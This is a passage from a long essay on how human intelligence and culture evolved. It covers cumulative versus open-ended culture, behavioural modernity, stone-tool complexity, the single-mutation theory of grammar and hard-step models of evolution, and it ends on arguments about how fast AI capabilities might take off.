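Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compare human culture with animal cultures and with other kinds of non-genetic inheritance, such as chemical marks on DNA that parents can pass on. They conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain why humans came to dominate other species. After considering seven alternatives, they settle on open-endedness, meaning that there seems to be no limit to the kinds of things human culture can produce. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the songs of humpback whales as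 an example of animal culture that changes, spreads between groups and becomes more complex. Unlike the variation in human culture, this variation is limited to songs.

*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already argued that accumulation isn't unique to humans and that open-endedness might better distinguish human culture. Some researchers are less ready to give up accumulation as the distinction. The 2025 review calls the evidence for accumulation in other animals tentative and the human forms unprecedented, and OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, treats the question as unresolved.

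The accumulation model shows why the distinction could matter, because accurate copying is of limited use to a species that has few things to discover. A pigeon's route can improve only until it is nearly straight, and a sheep can't arrive at fresh grass before the grass has grown. Suppose that recombination slows down as a population runs out of possibilities, and stops at 100 skills. With the lowest loss rate in the table, 0.07, the number of skills then settles at about 42 instead of growing without limit. That is fewer than the 50 skills of the table's worst copiers, who never ran out of possibilities.

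Winters (2019) reaches a related conclusion in *Escaping optimization traps*. In his simulation, populations get stuck once they have good solutions to their current problems, and they escape only if they explore fast enough for their solutions to create new problems. Individual innovation starts accumulation in the simulation, and learning from others keeps it going over long periods.

Culture therefore probably depends on both fidelity and open-endedness, since a population that can imagine endless new tools but forgets most of them won't get far either. But open-endedness is harder to explain by population size and contact alone. Even a very large population of sheep would have only a limited number of ways to reach fresh grass. Morgan and Feldman propose a cognitive basis for open-endedness. If they are right that it has one, culture doesn't settle the original question. The ability to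 think of indefinitely many new things to do is close to general intelligence, and we would still have to ask whether individuals acquired it gradually.

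## Tools, symbols and language: one late change or many small ones

Archaeologists can't tell from a skull whether its owner could think of endless new things to do, but that ability should affect what people make. They therefore look for beads, art, carved bone tools and elaborate burials, and they call the way of life behind them behavioural modernity. In Europe these appear together a little over 40,000 years ago. Some researchers think one genetic change made them possible, while others think the habits accumulated over hundreds of thousands of years.

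### Klein's late mutation

In *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, the archaeologist Richard Klein (1995) lists ten habits that he thinks first become clear between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. People began to carve bone, ivory and shell into standard shapes, to make undeniable art, to fish, and to carry good stone over scores or even hundreds of kilometres. They settled the coldest parts of northern Asia. Their tools also began to differ from place to place and to change quickly over time.

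People with modern or nearly modern skeletons had already lived in Africa for at least 50,000 years by then. In Klein's view they behaved much like Neanderthals. They flaked stone well, made fire and sometimes buried their dead, but they kept making the same few kinds of tools across a large and varied continent.

Klein proposes that the brain reorganised itself in Africa about 50,000 years ago, perhaps in a way that allowed rapid speech, and he later suggested that a mutation caused this. His main reason is the timing of changes in bodies and behaviour. For two million years both had changed slowly together, and some early advances in toolmaking roughly coincided with larger brains. Then bodies almost stopped changing while behaviour changed faster and faster. He thinks it is circular to credit a new kind of society or technology, because that sudden change would itself need explaining.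 The dates he had also fit a spread out of Africa. Ostrich-eggshell beads appeared in Kenya by 46,000 years ago, and similar signs appeared in southeastern Europe by about 43,000 years ago and in western Europe two or three thousand years later.

Klein acknowledges problems with his account. The brain had reached its present size more than 150,000 years ago, so the change must have been in its wiring, which skulls don't preserve. At Arcy-sur-Cure in France, a layer with Neanderthal-like teeth also contains bone pendants and traces of huts. Neanderthals may have copied their new neighbours, but Klein can't explain why, if they were able to copy, they didn't do so more widely. He also says barbed bone points from Katanda, in central Africa, would be a serious obstacle if they really are 90,000 to 155,000 years old.

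The human version of *FOXP2*, a gene involved in speech, can't be what separated modern humans from Neanderthals 50,000 years ago. Researchers have found the same variant in Neanderthals, according to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*. Before that discovery, a team in Germany reported in 2002 that the variant had spread within roughly the last 200,000 years, and Stanford Magazine's *RED ALL OVER* presented this as support for Klein.

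### Older finds in Africa

In their review *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that archaeologists saw a revolution because they had started with Europe. Modern humans brought these habits to Europe from elsewhere, so the finds there change abruptly, much as wheat appears abruptly in the Americas after 1492. In Africa, McBrearty and Brooks found the same habits at scattered sites, many of them far older than 50,000 years. They concluded that Africans had developed the habits gradually rather than all at once.

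Later finds have made a start date of 50,000 years ago hard to defend. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, people processed ochre, a red mineral pigment, about 100,000 years ago and were engraving regular patterns on pieces by about 77,000 years ago. In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) also cite engraved ostrich eggshells from two nearby rock shelters, and think such behaviour became routine from about 100,000 years ago.

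Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, found that innovations appeared at different times in different regions of Africa, and that some later disappeared. The innovations neither arrived together as a package nor increased steadily across the continent. Scerri and Will could not tie this pattern directly to a change in the brain.

The dispute centres on this patchiness. Klein doubts the early dates for carved bone points and fishing at Katanda because other large, carefully excavated African sites of the same age have no bone points or fish bones. But we would also expect a patchy record if small groups of able people invented things and then lost them. A population that grew, or came into closer contact with its neighbours, could have passed the threshold for cumulative culture without any change in the brain. That would answer Klein's complaint about circular explanations,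 if we knew that African populations had grown at the right times.

### How a record can mislead

The number of ancient beads in museums depends on how many beads people made, how many survived, and how thoroughly archaeologists have searched. Suppose each person made beads at the same rate 100,000 years ago as 40,000 years ago. If half of all buried beads decay every 20,000 years, the older beads are an eighth as likely to survive as the younger ones. If the later population was also five times as large, and archaeologists have searched ten times as large a share of the land where it lived, they will find 400 later beads for every early one, even though the rate at which each person made them never changed.

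An archaeologist could easily dismiss a single early bead. Klein accepts early art only if well-documented sites contain fairly large numbers of clearly patterned objects, because younger objects sometimes move down into older layers. This precaution is sensible, but it makes a gradual beginning look more abrupt because it excludes isolated early finds.

*Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025) examined the belongings of three groups of African foragers living today. These foragers have minds as modern as anyone's, yet they would leave very little lasting evidence of symbols or complex technology. A few commentators defended drawing conclusions from missing evidence. This is reasonable for stone tools, because stone hardly decays, so poor preservation can't explain why early stone tools varied so little.

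A sudden change can also look gradual. If each of ten regions started using beads within one generation, but at dates spread over 100,000 years, a chart of bead use across the whole continent would rise slowly. Dating errors also make a sudden change look more gradual, and a bead that slips into an older layer makes the change seem to start earlier than it did.

The oldest known example of something is rarely the first one made. The oldest known flaked stones are about 3.3 million years old, but *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the spread of known dates to estimate that hominins began flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago. Flaked stones are common and almost indestructible, so if 600,000 years of them could go undetected, the first bead could easily be tens of thousands of years older than the oldest one found.

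### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Stone survives so well that it offers the fairest comparison across long periods. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured how complicated toolmaking was at different times by counting procedural units, which are distinct steps such as turning the stone, preparing its edge or heating it to make it flake better. An earlier version of the work, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), lists 33 possible steps.

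Paige and Perreault needed to know how many steps toolmakers could manage without cumulative culture. Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo use up to six steps to make and repair brush-tipped sticks for catching termites. In one experiment, people struck flakes from randomly chosen spots on a stone with no plan for the final shape. Even this produced some objects resembling handaxes, and the longest sequence had five steps. Paige and Perreault also used the work of inexperienced human toolmakers.

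ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results for three periods:

| Years ago | Steps in a toolmaking sequence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 | 5 to 18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, because tools become significantly more complex than the baselines only after that. The date depends on how one sets the threshold. Paige's earlier version of the analysis used less data and put the date at about 1.8 million years ago, when the first seven-step sequence appears.

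The rise after 600,000 years ago is sudden on a scale of millions of years. The longest toolmaking sequences had gained only one step between the first two periods, and then they gained eleven. But that averages one extra step about every 55,000 years, or 2,200 generations, which is too slow for any toolmaker to have noticed.

Sampling explains part of the increase. Paige's version had 12 sequences from before about 800,000 years ago and 28 from between then and the end of the last ice age. Even if complexity had never changed, the longest of those 40 sequences would have had a 70 per cent chance of being in the later group, because that group is larger. But a larger sample doesn't raise the median in the same way, and the median doubled from 5 steps to 10, so the increase is probably real. Paige's statistical estimate for when steps began to accumulate faster runs from 740,000 to 40,000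 years ago. When he counted the types of technology at each site, he could not rule out a constant rate of growth.

Gaps in the record could also mislead if hominins had repeatedly lost toolmaking and reinvented it. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, checked the dates of the earliest African sites and found no gap long enough to suggest that this happened.

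Paige also compared species, which bears more directly on Klein's hypothesis. Six sequences from Neanderthals and their close relatives had 9 to 13 steps, with a median of 10.5. Eleven from modern humans before the end of the ice age had 7 to 15, with a median of 10. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference, and we can't learn about songs or fishing nets from stone tools. Still, by this measure the increase began long before Klein's date, and Neanderthals shared in it.

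### One mutation for grammar

A separate argument for a sudden change comes from linguistics. In their book *Why Only Us* (2016), the computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky propose that human grammar depends on one simple mental operation, which they call Merge. Merge takes two items and makes a set of them, and that set can then be one of the items in the next round. Here is how it builds the core of a sentence:

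| Merge combines | Result |
|---|---|
| "the" and "book" | {the, book} |
| "bought" and the last result | {bought, {the, book}} |
| "she" and the last result | {she, {bought, {the, book}}} |
| "said" and the last result | {said, {she, {bought, {the, book}}}} |
| "Tom" and the last result | {Tom, {said, {she, {bought, {the, book}}}}} |

The process can repeat without limit, giving sentences like "Ann thinks Tom said she bought the book", so there is no longest sentence. Merge can also combine a set it has already built with an item from inside that set. For example, it can turn {bought, what} into {what, {bought, what}}. This is how the theory explains why "what", the word for the thing bought, comes first in "What did she buy?"

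Berwick and Chomsky believe that Merge came from a single mutation in one individual. First, they argue that a mind either can reuse its own results without limit or it can't, so "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". Second, they think that symbolic behaviour appeared suddenly between the first modern humans and the move out of Africa, which left too little time for several mutations.

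They also hold that Merge first helped people to think and was used in conversation later. This avoids the problem that the first person with a mutation useful only for talking would have nobody to talk to, just as the first social learner would have few people worth copying.

### How likely is one large mutation?

De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the argument from time by accepting Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and asking whether one large mutation was a more likely route to language than several smaller ones. For either route, a useful mutation has to occur and then spread to everyone.

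Large improvements are rare. In the standard theory that de Boer and colleagues used, the chance that a new beneficial mutation raises fitness by at least s is

e^(−αs)

where 1/α is the average improvement. They set α at 30, so that the average beneficial mutation raises fitness by about 3.3 per cent. A large improvement is more likely to spread once it occurs, because its first few carriers are less likely to die out by bad luck. Their formulas give these figures for a population of 1,500:

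| Gain in fitness | Share of new beneficial mutations at least this large | Chance that a mutation with this gain spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 100% | 1 in 11 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubles fitness is about 50 times as likely to spread as one that adds 1 per cent, but this advantage is far too small to make up for its rarity. De Boer and colleagues then simulated the alternative by adding up successful mutations until their combined gain reached 100 per cent. By their formula, the average successful mutation adds about 6.5 per cent, so it takes about 16 of them. Nearly every simulated history included at least one mutation that added between 10 and 40 per cent. The most likely route was therefore somewhere between a single leap and thousands of tiny changes.

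There may also have been enough time. A mutation with a 6.5 per cent advantage spreads from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 146 generations. Sixteen such mutations in sequence would take less than 60,000 years, and several could spread at once. But this leaves out the wait for each mutation to occur, which might be long in a small population. The model also applies only if each mutation helps by itself. If some helped only in combination, the population would have had to cross a fitness valley.

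The extreme odds against a single mutation depend on two uncertain numbers. One is α, which comes from a small set of virus mutations because nobody has such data for apes. De Boer and colleagues deliberately rounded α in favour of large mutations, but the result is very sensitive to its value. If α is 30, fewer than one successful mutation in 500 billion would double fitness, compared with about one in 4,000 if α is 10.

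The benefit of Merge is the other uncertain number. De Boer and colleagues required the mutation to double fitness because the theory calls for an enormous advantage. But a mutation that raised fitness by only 10 per cent could still spread through most of a population in about 2,400 years, and nearly one in five successful mutations has a benefit at least that large. Berwick and Chomsky could therefore avoid most of the problem this calculation raises by claiming a smaller benefit. They would still have to explain how one mutation could build a new mental operation, since the model counts every kind of improvement, including better resistance to disease.

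De Boer and colleagues have a good answer to the claim that evolution had time for only one mutation. They conclude only that evolutionary theory gives no independent reason to believe in a single mutation, and they have not shown that one was impossible.

### Can there be half of Merge?

Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, dispute the other reason. They argue that Berwick and Chomsky confuse a simple description of what the mind does with a simple change in the brain. By the same reasoning, walking upright would need a single mutation, since it's also hard to imagine walking half upright. They know of no case in which one mutation produced a new behaviour.

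Martins and Boeckx also suggest a possible intermediate stage. Merge can join two separate items, or it can take an item from inside a set it has already built. They link the first use to sentences in which one relationship sits inside another, as in "the cat the dog chased escaped". They link the second to sentences with crossing relationships, which occur in Swiss German and put more strain on memory. Our ancestors might have evolved the first use long before the second.

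Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, reply that the proposed stages are more complicated than Merge, the operation they are supposed to lead to. Merge simply makes a set from two things, so an operation that works only on separate items, or only on items already inside a set, is Merge with an extra restriction. They add that even a simple question such as "where are you going" requires Merge to work on an item already inside a set, and that the theory linking crossed relationships to memory is about ordered strings of words, while Merge produces unordered sets.

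They seem to have the stronger argument about grammar. But a restriction that makes a definition longer may need no extra machinery in the brain. An ancestor who could join two words but couldn't hold the result in memory would have had a restricted form of Merge for that reason alone. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* likewise argues that joining items in pairs, doing so repeatedly and moving items around are separate properties, which linguists have grouped under one name.

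People can follow only a limited number of nested clauses. Most can work out "the cat the dog chased escaped", but almost nobody can follow "the cat the dog the man owned chased escaped". The rule that allows nesting may be all or nothing, but the number of layers a person can handle could have grown gradually, and each extra layer might have been useful.

Berwick and Chomsky also concede that language must have evolved through many steps before Merge, and that a formally simple operation need not have evolved in few steps. Their claim is only about the last step. In the Avida population that Lenski and colleagues traced, the hardest logic function also appeared in a single step, after nearly all the instructions it needed were in place. If Merge arrived like that, what people could do changed suddenly, after a long evolution that made the change possible.

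### The latest date for language

Genetic evidence limits how late the capacity for language could have arisen, by the same reasoning that suggested the capacity for reading and arithmetic is old. Every human population has language, so Miyagawa and colleagues infer that the capacity existed before the first lasting split among the ancestors of people alive today. That split separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from those of everyone else. Using the median of 15 genetic studies, they date the split to about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000.

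This is the latest possible date, and the capacity could be much older. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech and that language goes back at least half a million years, to before their lineage separated from ours. If they are right, language did not arise within the short window that Berwick and Chomsky propose.

Miyagawa and colleagues accept the more common view that only *Homo sapiens* shows consistent symbolic behaviour. They suggest that language triggered the spread of this behaviour, which would explain why symbols became routine some 35,000 years after the latest date for language. That is possible, but the gap is weak evidence for any particular cause, because the date of the split is uncertain by 20,000 years and the record of symbols is patchy.

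The limit is not strict, because populations that have split can still exchange genes. A mutation that arose after the split could have reached everyone if the populations had enough contact and the mutation was useful enough. This is most plausible under the theory that proposes a single, highly beneficial mutation. It is less plausible with Klein's date, which leaves much less time for the mutation to spread. He discusses evidence that people had already crossed at least 80 kilometres of open sea to Australia by 53,000 to 60,000 years ago. If those dates are right, a mutation that arose in Africa 50,000 years ago would have had to reach Australia after people had already settled there.

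## What a single case can show: observer selection and repeated evolution

Even if we knew exactly how fast human brains and culture grew, we would not know how likely that growth was to start. In the earlier fitness valley example, a lower mutation rate made the wait for a useful pair of mutations nearly a million times as long, but the pair spread just as fast once it arose.

A rare event can also lead to slow change. Cells with nuclei seem to have arisen only once, and the first animals appeared more than a billion years later. And fast change can be almost certain. In the tipping-point model, the brain triples within 27,000 years in any population whose diet improves enough.

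### Why our own existence proves so little

Bats find their way by sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is some evidence that it is not that hard. Shulman explains in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that the same reasoning fails for intelligence, because anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. If only one planet in a trillion produced intelligent life, everyone wondering about the odds would live on one of those rare planets. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

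In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom applied this to a popular argument about AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers could probably do it too.

In one version of the argument, engineers repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the animals alive at any one time have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. A simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take about 10³⁷ operations per second. Using other neuron models, they estimated a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, which evolution never did,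 but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

The other version treats evolution's success only as a sign that the problem is not extremely difficult. Both versions assume that the success was not a fluke. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilisation will find that it evolved on its own planet.

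### Two ways to reason from being here

Whether our existence favours one of these hypotheses depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if someone had picked you at random from a group of observers that includes you, called the reference class. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

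Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You are one of these people, and you later learn that your room number is 10 or lower.

| | Chance of heads before you know your room | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 50% | 99% |
| With self-indication added | 1% | 50% |

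If you use self-sampling alone, you start at even odds. Learning that your number is low then makes heads much more likely than tails, because only 1 per cent of the people in the tails case have a low number. If you add self-indication, you start nearly sure of tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that your number is low then brings you back to even odds.

For the evolution of intelligence, self-indication favours the easy hypothesis because it puts intelligent observers on far more planets, and the preference is so strong that almost no biological evidence could reverse it. Self-indication doesn't favour intelligence that evolves very quickly, since we appeared late in our planet's life. However, the same reasoning would make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if we initially gave that idea any chance at all. That seems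 far too much to conclude from the fact that we exist.

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, self-sampling alone does not favor either hypothesis. We then need evidence that observers would be more likely to see under one hypothesis than the other, such as the dates of major transitions and the abilities that evolved in other lineages.

### The hard-step model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligent life took nearly five billion years to appear on Earth, about half the Sun's total lifetime of about ten billion. The pace of evolution has little to do with how fast a star burns hydrogen, so the two times could easily have differed by a factor of a million. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared much earlier. If it typically took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an unexplained coincidence.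 Carter therefore concluded that it typically takes much longer. On most planets, the star would then die before intelligence evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would often appear late in the star's life.

He proposed that the path to intelligence included one or more hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time available. If n hard steps have to happen in order, and all of them do happen within a time T, then the expected gap between one step and the next is

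T/(n + 1)

The expected time left over at the end is the same. Carter proved this for steps of equal difficulty, and the economist Robin Hanson found that it also holds approximately when some steps are much harder than others. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), Hanson concluded that life's early start on Earth does not mean that life starts easily.

Hanson compared the steps to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error. Suppose a thief has one hour to open two locks in order. The first takes 10 hours on average and the second takes 1,000. The chance of opening both in time is about

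1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 20,000

where the half comes from the fixed order. Among the rare thieves who succeed, the first lock takes about 20 minutes on average, the second also takes about 20, and about 20 minutes are left. This is because each lock's small chance of opening hardly changes from one minute to the next. Given success, the two opening times are like two points dropped at random on a line, which divide it into three parts of equal average length. An easy lock that normally takes 30 seconds would still take about 30 seconds. But we can't tell from a successful hour which of the two hard locks was the harder one.

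Climate models suggest that the brightening Sun will end complex life on Earth in about a billion years, much sooner than Carter first assumed. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, therefore used a window of about six billion years, of which five sixths have passed. The last of n hard steps should come, on average, after n/(n + 1) of the window, so the five sixths that have passed fit five steps about a billion years apart. Carter preferred six steps if life began on Mars.

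The time remaining also limits how many hard steps there could have been. The chance that the last of n steps comes within the first 4.5 billion years of a 5.6-billion-year window is (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. For seven steps that is 21 per cent, but for a hundred it is about one in three billion. So even allowing for observer selection, there can't have been hundreds of hard steps spread over the history of life.

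Even allowing for observer selection, it is unlikely that several hard steps occurred in our recent past. Suppose there were six hard steps and the last was the appearance of humans. The other five would fall at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell in the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees is below 1 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was at most one hard step in that period. This leaves room for a single extremely improbable mutation for grammar, but not for a series of ten.

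Hanson's *New Hard Steps Results* reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the spacing result to branching paths, where several possible developments compete to happen first, though Aldous warned against relying too much on simple models.

### Did the environment set the pace?

Carter assumed that nothing in particular had delayed our arrival, but Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that conditions on Earth did. People can't live permanently in air with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere did not stay above that level until some 400 million years ago. Humans therefore could not have lived permanently on Earth during the first 91 per cent of its history. Cells with nuclei and animals also need oxygen, though much less. If each transition was likely once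 conditions allowed it, we arrived late because the right conditions took a long time to develop, and there may have been no hard steps at all.

Mills and colleagues also question the usual inference that certain steps were improbable because they happened only once. Other cases may have died out without leaving a trace. For example, the ancestors of plants took in photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three species of this kind of amoeba are known, compared with about half a million species of land plants. If they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. The first lineage to make a step may also prevent others from making it, by occupying the available habitats or changing the environment.

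They don't claim to have disproved the hard-step model. In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson (2025) grants that any one transition might have waited for the right environment. But he thinks that unless several of the major transitions were hard, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to be roughly evenly spaced, with about the same interval left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. He adds that without hard steps we would need another explanation for why we see no sign of other civilisations.

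The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals and humans. The longest of the four gaps between them is only two to three times the shortest. Randomly placed steps would give four gaps within a factor of three of each other only about 10 per cent of the time. But people chose these candidates knowing their dates, and some writers proposed even spacing as a test for which steps to include.

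Carter had already answered the point about oxygen. Photosynthetic organisms produced it, so a long wait for oxygen could itself result from a hard step in biology. Mills and colleagues similarly accept that a version of the model would still hold if the rise of oxygen was improbable.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) quantified the argument in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They considered expected waiting times from less than a day to 10¹⁹ years and gave each order of magnitude the same probability. For three successive transitions (life, cells with nuclei, and intelligence), this gave a 27 per cent probability that a planet like Earth had a better than 1 in 100 chance of completing all three. The probability fell to 0.2 per cent once they included the dates of the transitions on Earth.

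This depends heavily on the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years. The dates rule out very short waits, but they fit a wait of a trillion years about as well as one of a trillion trillion years. If the limit were about six billion years, there would be about a 50 per cent probability that Earth's chance was better than 1 in 10. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that the later transitions had to wait for oxygen, short waits became more likely, but very long ones remained possible. Adding the self-indication assumption ruled out the very long ones.

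So the dates alone can't settle the dispute. If human-level intelligence could have evolved at any time from 400 million years ago to a billion years from now, a single hard step would happen as early as it did here on 29 per cent of the planets where it happens at all. An easy step that needed a few hundred million years of animal evolution would fit the dates at least as well.

### Abilities that evolved more than once

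A second, independent origin is better evidence of how likely a step is. Observers will always find that each step necessary for their existence happened on their planet, but they need not find that it happened more than once. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that one repetition is enough to rule out a step being astronomically rare. Multicellular life, for example, has evolved more than 40 times.

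The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, with more nervous tissue relative to body size than fish or reptiles. They remember, signal to each other visually and use tools.

Birds are closer relatives, but our common ancestor with them lived more than 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty that, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* credits the crow family with planning for future needs and reasoning about causes. Parrots, which belong to a separate branch of birds, are good at solving problems too.

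Similar behaviour could still come from brain circuits that birds and mammals both inherited. In both groups, sensory information passes through a chain of three types of neuron in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the cerebral cortex in mammals. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) compares how these circuits form in chicks, mice and geckos to test whether they have a common origin. The researchers labelled neurons produced at different stages of a chick's development and checked where in the circuit they ended up. In one of the two chick circuits studied, the neurons that receive signals from the senses form first, while in mice other neurons form before them. That chick circuit also grows from a different part of the embryonic brain than the mouse cortex does. The researchers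 concluded that the circuits probably evolved separately and came to work in similar ways. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

However, the brains did not evolve from scratch. Chicks and mice have very similar inhibitory neurons, though their excitatory neurons differ a good deal. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) also found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. In the hippocampal regions, even the excitatory types are similar.

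Shared ancestry limits what we can infer from repeated evolution. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. Similarly, the worm-like ancestor of octopuses and humans may have had some inconspicuous feature that later made large, clever brains possible. If evolving that feature was a hard step, observer selection would hide the difficulty. Still, several lineages evolved memory, learning and tool use from simple nervous systems like that ancestor's, so those abilities were probably not hard steps once such nervous systems existed.

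### From clever animals to humans

There is no such evidence for the last step, because only the human lineage is known to have developed science or anything close to it. Octopuses and crows show that evolution can repeatedly produce animals that use tools, but it does not follow that further evolution of the same kind would produce one that does algebra. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess with methods that don't carry over to much else.

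The lack of a second case, though, is weak evidence that the step was hard. The first species to develop technology can spread across the planet within a few thousand generations and drive its closest competitors to extinction, long before another lineage catches up. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, with our species eliminating the others. But Neanderthals were so closely related to us that we could learn little from them about how often lineages like those of crows or octopuses might evolve such intelligence.

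The hard-step model itself gives some reason to doubt that the last step was hard. Great apes have existed for about 15 million years. If the step was hard and only a great ape could take it, the wait should have been close to a billion years on average, and the chance of a wait as short as 15 million years would be less than 2 per cent. This assumes that apes would otherwise have lasted close to a billion years, or would have evolved again. If monkeys or crows could have taken the same step, it had been possible for longer, and its timing is less surprising.

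Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, disagree with both Mills and the usual lists of hard steps. They conjecture that evolution crossed two truly hard thresholds, the genetic code and symbolic language. In each case, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. Genes encode the molecules that read genes, and the ability to learn a language is useful only if people already share one. A population therefore has to acquire both halves together. This resembles Boyd and Richerson's valley, where the first individuals able to copy others find little worth copying. But an animal can understand simple signals before it has language, so the two halves could have improved together in small steps.

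Shulman suggests that if few hard steps separate animals from humans, AI might go from the level of a chimpanzee to that of a person with little warning. But an easy step can still be slow, and a hard one could be fast or slow. For example, if the first shared symbols appeared through extraordinary luck, full grammar could have followed within a hundred generations or taken ten thousand.

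## From human evolution to AI: the arguments and their premises

Shulman's suggestion that AI might pass from a chimpanzee's level to a person's with little warning is part of a long dispute about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative capability. Participants mostly argue in blog posts and online conversations, and often leave a premise or two unstated. Once the premises are written out, we can check some of them against fossils, genes and tools, but others depend on what one decides to measure.

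### The argument for a jump

Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff with Hanson in 2008. He returned to it with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in a long online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). His argument from human evolution runs roughly like this:

1. Few genetic changes separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees.
2. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, including things like nuclear engineering that no ancestor ever had to do.
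3. The genetic changes are responsible for the difference.
4. So a small change to a mind's design can add ability in many fields at once.
5. AI developers may hit on a change of this kind.

Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of our effect on the world.

The first premise is empirical and roughly true, but much depends on what counts as "few". Tripling the brain alone might have taken more than a thousand very small mutations, which together are hardly a small change. Still, the time since the split was too short for an entirely new kind of brain to evolve, and that may be all Yudkowsky needs. Most of the machinery for doing physics must already have been present in an ape.

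The third premise is weaker. People who lived 100,000 years ago could probably have learned arithmetic, yet human power over the world hardly grew for most of the time since. This is Magnus Vinding's main objection in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He argues that we differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic knowledge and technology that builds on earlier technology, and that in both respects early humans were closer to chimpanzees than to us. He also describes gaining each of these as a zero-to-one step, which a species can take only once. On his view, AI can improve on our physics but can't repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

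Vinding is right about the timing. Even if the step can't recur, as he claims, later growth can still be enormous. Most of the growth in human numbers came after people already had language and cumulative technology.

Yudkowsky's account allows for culture. He thinks the later inventions needed no new brain machinery, so they could come very fast by the standards of genetic change. This suggests a weaker third premise, that the genetic changes were necessary for the difference but did not produce it alone. The fourth step still more or less follows, but the weaker premise gives no reason to expect the effect soon after the change. In the human case, the effect took tens of thousands of years to appear.

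### Christiano's reply about what selection favoured

Christiano had already offered an explanation of the human jump that would not carry over to AI. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues as follows:

1. Natural selection improves gradually whatever it currently favours, but other abilities can change abruptly.
2. It was hardly favouring technology, science or the accumulation of culture in chimpanzees and their ancestors.
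3. So simple changes that would greatly improve these abilities could remain unused for a long time, until selection began to favour them.
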